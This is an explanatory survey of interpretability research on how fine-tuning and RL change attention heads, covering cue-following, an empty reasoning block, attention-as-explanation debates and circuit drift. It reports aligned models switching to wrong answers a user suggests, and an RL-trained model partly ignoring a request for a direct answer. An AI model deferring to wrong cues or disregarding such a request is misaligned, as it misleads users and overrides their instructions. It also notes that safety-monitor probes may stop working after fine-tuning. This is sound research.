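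In each model, the researchers patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how many switches each patch reversed. They then patched the top eight together on other switches. This restored the correct answer in 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. The four kinds of cue seem to share most of these heads. When the researchers left out one kind of cue while choosing the heads, patching the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of that kind's switches in the two models tested.

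The result is less clear outside these conditions. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight heads reversed only 44% of switches. When models answered open questions in their own words, patching the main heads reversed 16% of switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, where patching one random set of heads reversed 5%.

Patching a finished model doesn't show whether alignment training built these heads. To test this, the researchers took an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the query and output matrices of six of the main heads with those from the base model. The SFT model chose the cued option on 80% of the test prompts before the change and on 81% to 82% after it. But copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. So training seems to have changed what these heads receive from earlier layers much more than the heads themselves.

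### Cue-following in plain text and in chat format

Most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so they look resistant to cues there because they have few correct answers to lose. Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore compared the models in both formats, using only questions that the base and aligned versions both answered correctly without the cue. The table shows the percentage of these answers that switched to the cued option.

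| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned | Chat format, base | Chat format, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

Alignment appears to make Gemma and Llama give in more in chat format and less in plain text. Only OLMo-2 gave in more in both formats after alignment, and its plain-text increase was not significant when the researchers took the answers from generated text.

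About 200 training examples were enough to produce the behaviour in chat format. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base model on ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The fine-tuned model then chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples. The eight heads found in Llama's instruction-tuned version accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches. Training on 200 examples of code had a similar effect.

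Without these examples, the model answered only about 3% of the questions correctly in chat format. The examples may therefore have taught it to answer in that format, with its existing habits carrying over, but a test without any training suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The researchers put eight ordinary exchanges before each question, either as chat turns or as the same text without the role markers. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly after both versions, it gave in to the cue on 46% after the chat turns and on none after the plain text. The difference is large, but the 41 items come from only 11 distinct questions and the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance.

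### Swapping attention between DPO and RL checkpoints

Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from successive stages of training, so researchers can test what the last stage, RL, changed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measured how much a cue naming a wrong option raises that option's probability. This effect was larger after RL than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests. The increases ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where RL changed the weights 45 times less than it did in the 8B model.

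The researchers then swapped attention weights between the DPO and RL checkpoints of Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They chose the six layers just below the first "reader" head, their name for a head that attends mainly to the letter of the cued option. They call a head a "writer" if patching it reverses many switches but it attends mostly to something else. If $S$ is the effect of the cue, the result of a swap is

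$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}$$

A value of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means the model reached the other checkpoint's level. In each cell below, the first number is for the RL checkpoint with DPO attention, and the second is for the DPO checkpoint with RL attention. All the cues were suggested answers.

| Layers swapped | Tülu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
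|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Layers with reader heads | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Layer with the main writer head | 0.68, 0.64 | – |
| Six middle layers and writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | – |

OLMo has no separate writer layer, because its strongest head does both jobs. The swap worked in both directions, and answers to questions without cues stayed correct. This is some of the best evidence that a training stage changed behaviour by changing attention. But the change in behaviour was small. In a closely related test, the two checkpoints differed by about 6 percentage points, so moving 70% of the way from one to the other means a change of about 4 points. The swaps used only 57 questions for Tülu and 54 for OLMo.

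The researchers required in advance that the six middle layers have more than twice the effect of any control set that avoided both them and the reader layers. Tülu failed this test because some of the random control sets included the writer layer and had effects of 0.63 to 0.74. The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each model that also avoided the writer layer, and none had an effect as large as 0.3. So attention in several middle layers matters, and the six chosen layers aren't uniquely important. The researchers discovered the writer layer's role on the same questions, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

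They list 13 rules that their results did not meet, including several for the experiments on attention. For example, when they tried the swap on two other kinds of cue, it had an effect of 0.48 to 0.78 wherever the checkpoints differed measurably, but one random control reached 0.47, above the limit of 0.3. They recorded the rules in their own project log, which has no outside timestamps. Still, readers can see which predictions failed, which few studies in this area allow.

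Comparing the reader heads' attention before and after RL could have been misleading about what caused the change in behaviour. In both models, these heads attended to the cued letter more often after RL than after DPO. But when the researchers adjusted only these heads' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint, the effect was 0.36 to 0.37 in OLMo and about zero in Tülu. In OLMo, the heads' total attention to the cue's text fell during RL, while the model's tendency to follow the cue rose.

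### What changed inside attention

The researchers also swapped the queries, the keys and the values (what a head copies) separately in the six middle layers.

| Taken from the other checkpoint | Tülu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Queries had the largest effect in both models, so the RL stage seems to have worked mainly by changing what each token's query matches. The researchers had expected values to have an effect below 0.3, but in Tülu it was at least 0.3, so what the heads copy also matters in that model. The effects in a column need not add up, because queries and keys jointly determine attention.

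In Tülu, adding one fixed vector in each middle layer, whatever the question, was enough to reproduce the effect of swapping queries. This vector was the average difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last token, and adding it had an effect of about 0.5. In OLMo, the same method had an effect of only 0.23 to 0.24, so the change there must depend more on the particular prompt.

### Correct cues and wrong ones

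If attention to a cue causes errors, an obvious remedy is to reduce it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin multiplied attention to the cue by a factor $\lambda$ in every layer and rescaled the rest. In Gemma-2-2b, a wrong suggestion normally led the model to choose the named option on 84% of questions, compared with 14% without a suggestion. With $\lambda=0.1$ this fell to 31%, which removes

$$\frac{84-31}{84-14}\approx 75\%$$

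of the harm. But the same change made correct suggestions less useful. Accuracy with a correct suggestion fell from 98% to 67%, and it was 57% when the model could not attend to the suggestion at all. Reducing attention therefore removed 76% of the benefit as well. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit.

Stronger attention does not necessarily mean better judgement. The heads bring the user's suggestion into the answer, but nothing in the experiment indicates that they assess whether it is right. When the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, Gemma still chose the option the user named on 71% of questions.

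The tests of training stages used only wrong cues, so they don't show whether the RL stage also made the models better at using correct ones. If it did, the increase in following wrong cues would look less like failing to select relevant input and more like relying more on the user in general. That reliance is more useful the more often users are right.

### An empty reasoning block

The cue study concerns misleading text, but an RL stage can also change how a model responds to a marker in the chat template. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. To request a direct answer, the template inserts an empty reasoning block, with nothing between the markers for the start and end of reasoning.

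In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO in the direct mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 contest problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Before training, the model already scored 74% when allowed to reason at length. The researchers suspected that the training had mostly made this existing reasoning available in the direct mode.

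To measure such a shift, they had the original model process the same text in both modes and took the difference $v$ between its average activations in a middle layer. If $\delta$ is the change that RL makes to the activations in direct mode, then

$$\alpha=\frac{\delta\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

measures how far RL moved the model towards the reasoning mode. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means movement along $v$ equal to the whole difference between the modes. RL moved the 8B model to 0.56.

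About 90% of the original model's heads gave the empty block less than 1% of their attention. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the response from attending to the block, without any training. Blocking this attention in every head produced an $\alpha$ of 1.11, similar to deleting the block. Blocking it only in the 5% of heads that attended most to the block produced an $\alpha$ of 0.78, compared with 0.03 for the same number of random heads. So a small group of heads is largely responsible for keeping the model in direct mode.

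They then copied the output of one head at a time from the RL model into the original model. A single head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift, and the strongest heads in the two smaller models produced 37% and 54%. At every model size, the three heads with the largest effects were all among the 5% that attended most to the block. The ranking also held on separate responses.

This shows that much of the shift passes through heads that read the block, but not that RL made those heads attend to the block less. Copying a head's output transfers any changes in both where the head attends and what information it takes from there. Swapping only the attention weights, as Gupta, Zhang and Jin did, would separate the two.

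The link from these heads to better accuracy is also indirect. In a separate test, the researchers swapped an eight-dimensional part of the two models' activations that separates the two modes. Giving the RL model the original model's values lowered its accuracy from 41% to 24%, removing 75% of the gain. The reverse swap gave the original model 50% of the gain. Swapping the eight directions in which activations vary most removed only 22%. But swapping only the average difference between the modes also removed just 22%, and $\alpha$ measures movement along nearly the same direction. The single-head results therefore explain movement in a direction that by itself accounts for less than a quarter of the gain.

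This result is hard to classify as better or worse selection of relevant input. The empty block is relevant because it marks a request for a direct answer. RL rewarded only correct answers, which longer reasoning makes more likely, and the model partly stopped following the marker. This made it better at mathematics but less responsive to the request.

### Directing attention to the relevant document

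Researchers can also test whether more attention to the relevant text improves answers. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 attention heads by how much they attended to that document while the model answered. Only 37 heads gave it more than 10% of their attention. The top heads gave the relevant document more attention than any single distractor when the model was right, but gave at least one distractor more attention when it was wrong.

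This correlation again doesn't show which causes which, so the researchers changed the attention directly. They replaced $\pi$, the share of a head's attention on the relevant document, with $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled the other weights. With $\tau=0.1$, a share of 20% becomes 85%. Doing this in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, while nearly eliminating those heads' attention to the document lowered it to 32%. With no relevant document in the prompt, accuracy was 28%.

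So attention in a few heads can largely determine whether the model uses the right document. This effect is much larger than that of steering attention towards the user's text as a whole, which makes sense because here the researchers directed the heads to the correct document. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if the selection problem were solved some other way, but doesn't solve it.

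Focus directions are an attempt to do without those labels at the time of use. The researchers left the model's weights fixed and trained two vectors for each head, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, to increase attention to relevant documents in half the data. On the other half, they added these vectors to the head's queries and keys, so that the score became

$$\frac{(q_i+\alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j+\alpha d_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

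where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the change. With $\alpha=0.3$ in the top 20 heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. Subtracting the vectors lowered it, to 47.2% in the example that Zhu, Li and colleagues give on their poster. Too strong a push also did harm, because distractors began to gain attention as well. At $\alpha=1$, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

The formula helps explain why these gains are smaller. By itself, $d_K$ adds the same amount to a query's score for every token, so it cancels in the softmax unless position encoding changes its effect from token to token. This leaves $\alpha\,d_Q\cdot k_j$. The documents come before the question, so their keys can't depend on it, and this term favours the same tokens whatever the question is. Within one head, the added vector therefore can't determine which document answers the question. It can only make the model's existing matching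 more effective, for instance by drawing attention away from the sink. Consistent with this, most of the extra attention to the relevant document came from the sink, and attention to the distractors did not fall.

With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the Llama base model scored 52.7% on HotpotQA and the instruction-tuned model scored 62.0%. Adding directions taken from the tuned model raised the base model's score to 56.0%, closing about a third of the gap. This is modest evidence that some of the benefit of post-training on this task comes from changes in attention, though the researchers chose this task from many as an illustration.

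Results on the full benchmark of long inputs were weak. Zhu, Li and colleagues report that adding or subtracting the directions improved 34 of 48 task averages, using the best of four settings for each. Even if no setting had a real effect, the best of four would beat the unmodified model on roughly 32 to 38 of the 48 by chance. The best setting raised the overall averages of the three instruction-tuned models by less than one point at 32,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that each task may need its own direction.

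### Training attention to respond to examples

He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested an objective that trains attention directly, using Llama-2-7B. They gave the model prompts with four worked examples, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled. A model that learns from the examples should do better with the correct labels, and its attention might also differ between the two versions.

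They measured the difference as the distance $\|p-q\|$ between the last token's attention weights in the two versions, averaged over the heads in layers 8 to 16. The distance is largest, at $\sqrt{2}$ or about 1.414, when each head puts all its attention on one token in one version and on a different token in the other. During fine-tuning, they added a loss term that rewards a larger distance, and the average distance rose from 0.516 to 1.413.

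The model did not get better at using the examples on held-out questions. Its accuracy was one point lower with correct labels than with shuffled ones, and its score on MMLU fell from 37% to 28%, close to guessing. The objective requires attention to change but doesn't specify which tokens it should shift to. The most-attended token was a label in 58% of cases before training and 26% afterwards, when heads often attended to punctuation or other formatting instead.

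The failure is less complete than it looks. Models fine-tuned without the extra term also gained only 0.5 to 3.5 points from correct labels on those questions, so the test could show only a small loss. On an easier task with two arbitrary labels, the model with the extra term gained 35 points from correct examples, compared with 19 to 30 for the other fine-tuned models. It could still learn from examples on that task, even though its attention had changed almost as much as the measure allows and its general knowledge score had dropped.

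## Do attention weights show what a model uses?

He and Hu's training objective changed Llama-2-7B's attention almost as much as possible without making the model better at using its examples. One possible reason is that a head's attention to a token only partly determines how much the token affects the answer. The vector the head copies from the token may be very small, it may mostly contain information from other tokens, or later layers may not use it.

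### From attention to output

Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ to a head's output at token $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)=W_O v_j$ is the vector the head copies from token $j$. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, a comma and a name.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of copied vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Name | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

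The name gets a ninth as much attention as the comma but contributes more than three times as much to the output. If fine-tuning then cuts the name's attention from 0.1 to 0.05 and lengthens its vector from 3 to 9, its contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Someone looking only at a plot of attention would see the drop and could wrongly conclude that the name now had less effect on the output.

The last column is the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020) proposed this measure and applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token received a lot of attention, but its copied vectors tended to be shorter where it received more attention (a rank correlation of −0.69). It therefore contributed little, as expected of an attention sink.

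BERT also copied shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones. When special tokens and punctuation were excluded, a word's rarity had a correlation of 0.69 with the length of its vector and 0.28 with the attention it received. So BERT seems to limit the influence of uninformative words mainly by copying less from them. Measuring only attention to rare words, as Perlman and colleagues did in RankLLaMA, would miss this kind of selection.

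Vector length is still an imperfect measure of what the model uses. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

The copied vector may also contain little of the word at that position. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how sensitive each of BERT's vectors is to small changes in each input word. The word at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 31% of the total sensitivity after the first layer and 11% after the last. That word usually had more influence than any other single word, but in the last two layers another word had more influence for about 30% of tokens. A head in a late layer that attends to "Paris" may therefore be collecting information that an earlier head copied there from elsewhere in the sentence.

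*Attention rollout* and *attention flow* are meant to correct for this by following attention back through the layers to the original words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) reports that both match the effect of blanking out each word more closely than raw attention does. Both use only attention weights, so they don't account for the size of what each head copies.

Even when the relevant information reaches the right place, the rest of the network may not use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures average over all heads and layers, so they could hide differences in a few important heads. But they show that average attention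 to an instruction can be a poor guide to whether the model follows it.

### Different attention, same prediction

Researchers debated this problem before transformers became the usual choice for such tasks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward. Many papers had presented attention heatmaps from such models as explanations of their predictions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the heatmaps were good explanations, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

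For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention and by two other measures: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on IMDb film reviews and only 0.07 to 0.21 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

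Agreement was much better when a layer that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network. The averages rose to about 0.67 on film reviews and 0.75 to 0.79 on the sports posts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from mixing information between words. When a vector contains information about only one word, attention to it is a fairly good guide to that word's importance.

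In the second test, they changed the attention weights of a trained model and left everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when one word had received most of the attention. For each text, they then searched for the attention pattern that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two patterns was often close to its maximum of 0.69. For one negative film review, the original model attended mostly to "waste", while the alternative pattern attended to "was" and gave the same prediction.

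The one clear exception was when a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. In those cases, changing the model's attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are strong evidence of diabetes, so a model that doesn't attend to them has no other evidence to use.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) removed parts of what the attention layer received and, consistent with the first test, found that attention was only a noisy predictor of importance. However, *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that weak correlation between importance rankings is uninformative, because established explanation methods often disagree with one another. Jain and Wallace had said that their comparison measures, gradients and leaving words out, were not a ground truth, but these agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

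### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the model reduces each one to a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights for each review separately, without requiring that any one model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on the same kind of model.

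The first test made attention equal for all words and retrained the model. On news articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention there and changing it could reveal little. On the diabetes data, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they retrained each model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, so a large difference between two attention patterns on those notes means little. Gao and colleagues used two releases of Vicuna as a similar baseline.

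The third test checked whether a different model could use the attention weights. It used a simple network that sees each word without its context, and fixed how much weight the network gave each word. The fourth test trained a second full model to match the original's predictions while attending differently, so that a single model now produced all the alternative patterns. This succeeded on all four remaining datasets, with an average divergence of at least 0.4 and almost no loss in F1. The simple network was also given weights from alternative models of this kind.

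| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were more useful than the ones the simple network learned itself, so the original weights aren't arbitrary. Weights from the alternative model were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternative patterns are not equally good explanations.

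The IMDb result can be read another way, though. The alternative model there had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's. It could attend to uninformative words and still predict well because its recurrent network had carried information from the informative words to those positions. The simple network processes only the words themselves, so the same weights didn't help it. The test therefore measures whether attention picks out words that are informative on their own, not whether the model relied on the vectors it attended to. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because that alternative model's F1 had dropped to 0.690.

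Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a prediction can have several plausible explanations, so finding a second doesn't discredit the first. They agree that the alternative models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

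Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't refute Jain and Wallace's narrower claim that a heatmap alone can't establish that a model made its prediction because of the highlighted words. But their results do show that trained attention contains information about which words matter. Both sets of experiments used small recurrent classifiers, so neither indicates how reliable any particular head in a large transformer is. Training can also lower the attention on tokens that a model still relies on.

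Some attention heads do seem to be good indicators of what a model uses. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found a head in Vicuna that attends almost entirely to the answer in the supplied text, and used it to identify the source of the model's answers. Other heads in the same circuit also attended to unrelated tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how much weight to give each head when predicting how removing a source would change the model's output. This method did about as well as others that need much more computation. Both papers used evidence from outside the attention weights to determine which heads to trust, and fine-tuning could change which heads those are.

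### The part of attention that can affect the output

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention patterns can also produce the same output in transformers. For example, if a head copies a single number from each of three tokens, and the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same output, even though the middle token gets most of the attention in the first case and none in the second.

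Real heads copy vectors, but the same thing happens once the input has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of dimension $d_v$, the weights can change in at least

$$n-d_v-1$$

independent directions without affecting the head's output. In Llama-2-7B, where $d_v$ is 128, that is 871 directions for an input of 1,000 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues therefore split a head's attention into two parts. One part cancels out when the head multiplies it by the value vectors. The other, which they call effective attention, produces the entire output. In the example, effective attention is about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for both patterns. These weights don't sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

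Effective attention may differ from the weights the head used, because it is the smallest set of weights that would give the same output. In the example's second pattern, the head gave the middle token a weight of 0, yet that token's effective attention is 0.29. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights again sum to 1.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof considers only what happens after a head has computed its weights. A head computes them from queries and keys of limited size, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights separately from the model that computes them.

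Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used effective attention to recheck Kovaleva and colleagues' findings on fine-tuned BERT. They fine-tuned the model on five tasks and compared effective with ordinary attention in the last layer. Under effective attention, the separator token and punctuation lost most of their prominence on nearly every task, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. The summary token kept its share, which conflicts with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that it contributes little.

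Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most by both measures, so the earlier result, which concerns only the size of the change, doesn't depend on the part of attention that cancels out.

### Why a head attends where it does

Newer methods ask what makes a head attend to a particular token. They use the fact that a score is a product of two vectors, each of which is a sum of simpler parts. If $x_i=\sum_a p_a$ for the reading token and $x_j=\sum_b r_b$ for the token it reads, then

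$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_a\sum_b\,(W_Q\,p_a)\cdot(W_K\,r_b)$$

Each term is the amount that one pair of parts adds to the score or takes away from it.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's vectors into a small number of features that people can often interpret. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, certain heads attended to the option "1945" largely because its vector contained a feature for correct answers. Weakening that feature on "1945" and adding it to another option changed the model's answer.

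In this case the model had identified the right answer before these heads attended to it, so their attention was partly a result of that selection. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found much the same with heads that attend to the option a model is about to choose.

The method explains a token's score but not its share of attention, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ACC++. It breaks each vector down by the earlier head or MLP that produced each part, and by the directions the attention head responds to. It then removes the most influential parts one by one, recomputing the softmax over the whole input each time, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. Repeating this for each earlier head traces a circuit from a single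 run of the model.

On a task that requires working out which of two people receives something, the circuits in Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 components, down from 688 with an earlier version of the method. In Gemma, a language model could describe 31% of the signals between components better than chance, compared with 63% in the much smaller GPT-2. When the researchers gave the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals directing them often differed by language. So finding the same heads before and after fine-tuning, as several studies have, doesn't establish that those heads still respond to the same signals.

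A researcher who already suspects which feature a head responds to can test this more directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares queries and keys that match on a chosen feature with pairs that don't, holding other features constant. The difference isolates the directions through which that feature affects attention. In a small artificial model, exchanging two tokens' values along these directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. The paper also finds such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The method can find only the features a researcher thinks to test, and it works less well when a head encodes several features in the same dimensions.

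These methods explain only where a head reads from. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that attract a head's attention may not be the ones that affect its output. The three studies also traced models that had already been trained. Applying the same methods before and after fine-tuning could show which pairs of features gained influence, which would come closer to explaining how training changes selection.

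### What a comparison of attention can establish

Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning can show that a head attends more to the relevant text, if both models process the same text and the increase exceeds the variation between training runs. If a head's attention weights on an input stay the same after fine-tuning, any change in its output must come from the vectors it copies.

Claims about what the model uses, or why it improved, need an intervention:

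| Claim about fine-tuning | A test of the claim |
|---|---|
| The model relies more on the relevant text | Remove or replace the text in both models and compare how much their answers change |
| The change in attention improved the answers | Swap attention weights between the two models |
| The heads now copy more useful information | Swap value vectors and keep each model's own attention |
| A head attends for a new reason | Alter the suspected feature in its queries or keys in both models |

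A head may matter even if intervening on it has no effect, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to alter the keys in roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads to stop it from recalling the name "Sally" after "Aunt". When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

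## Which readings of a model's internals survive fine-tuning?

To swap attention between two models, a researcher has to know which heads to swap, and often learns this from the model before its latest training. Finding a circuit takes a lot of work, so researchers would like to reuse it in new versions of the model. Many safety monitors use a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal vectors, and developers often keep the old probe when they update the model.

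Some of these readings change little with fine-tuning. Gupta and Gupta found nearly the same eight grounding heads after every kind of training they checked, with similar results in larger models. In Qwen2.5-3B, all eight stayed the same after GRPO, SFT and DPO. In the 7B model, seven of the eight stayed the same after DPO, whereas two random sets of eight from its 784 heads would share 0.08 heads on average. But the training was light (1,500 examples for SFT), and the models could already follow the supplied text fairly often. Studies of other kinds of training have found much more change.

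### New heads for mathematical reasoning

*Thinking Sparks!* follows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through SFT and, separately, GRPO on mathematics problems. The researchers searched for a circuit every 100 training steps, using problems from the AIME contest. They also compared two models before and after DeepSeek distilled them (trained them by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning), and repeated the SFT and GRPO experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

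Patching every connection in a model would take too long, so they used an approximation called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of component $u$ on two contrasting texts. The score of the connection from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}g_v^{(k)}$$

where $g_v^{(k)}$ is the gradient of the change in the model's output with respect to $v$'s input, taken at $m$ points between the two texts. The connections with the highest scores form the circuit. The researchers call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not the original's.

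After distillation, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads were still in the circuit, along with many new ones. SFT also kept adding heads, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most remained to the end. But during GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and the final set of new heads was small. In Llama, though, GRPO added many heads after step 500.

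To test whether the new heads matter, the researchers disabled 5 to 10 of them in the distilled models. For comparison, they also disabled heads found only in the original circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
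| 1.5B | Original circuit only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original circuit only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

This is weak evidence that the new heads do the reasoning. Each year's AIME test has 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's drop on the 2024 test amounts to one problem. In the 7B model, disabling any of the three sets of heads raised the 2024 score. Disabling about ten of the heads that SFT added lowered scores much more, often to near zero. But setting heads to zero can break a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, as zeroing the trivia heads did in the 1.5B model.

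An "emergent" head isn't necessarily new. When the researchers halved the output of some GRPO heads in the *original* model, its AIME score fell from 13.3 to 3.3 and its score on another mathematics test rose from 56 to 63. Those heads were already affecting the original model's answers, though they weren't in its circuit.

The prompts may also explain some of the difference. For both the original model and the reasoning model, the researchers used the model's own style of opening as the main text and the other model's style as the contrast. A change of format can alter a circuit without any training. In Qwen3-8B, they found that many more heads became active when the chat template turned reasoning off.

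### Circuits that drift during SFT

In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, the question is whether a circuit found now can guide later training. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for ten passes over the data, usually on a target task and a second task whose performance they wanted to preserve. Their circuits connect individual weight matrices, and the effect $I$ of a connection is how much the output changes when they patch it. They used three measures:

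- Circuit distance adds up how much every connection's effect has changed, $\sum|I_{\text{before}}-I_{\text{after}}|$, after rescaling to make tasks comparable.
- Circuit stability concerns one model at one moment. They find the circuit twice, each time from a random fifth of the data, and correlate the two rankings of connections. They take a high correlation to mean that the model has learned the task well.
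- Circuit conflict compares two tasks in the same model. They translate each circuit into a logical formula and count the smallest set of clauses that can't all be true together. A higher count suggests that the tasks compete for the same components.

Circuits changed throughout training, and attention changed more than the MLPs. Circuits also changed, though less, for tasks the model had already mastered. On a task about gendered pronouns, where accuracy started above 85%, training still replaced many of the important components.

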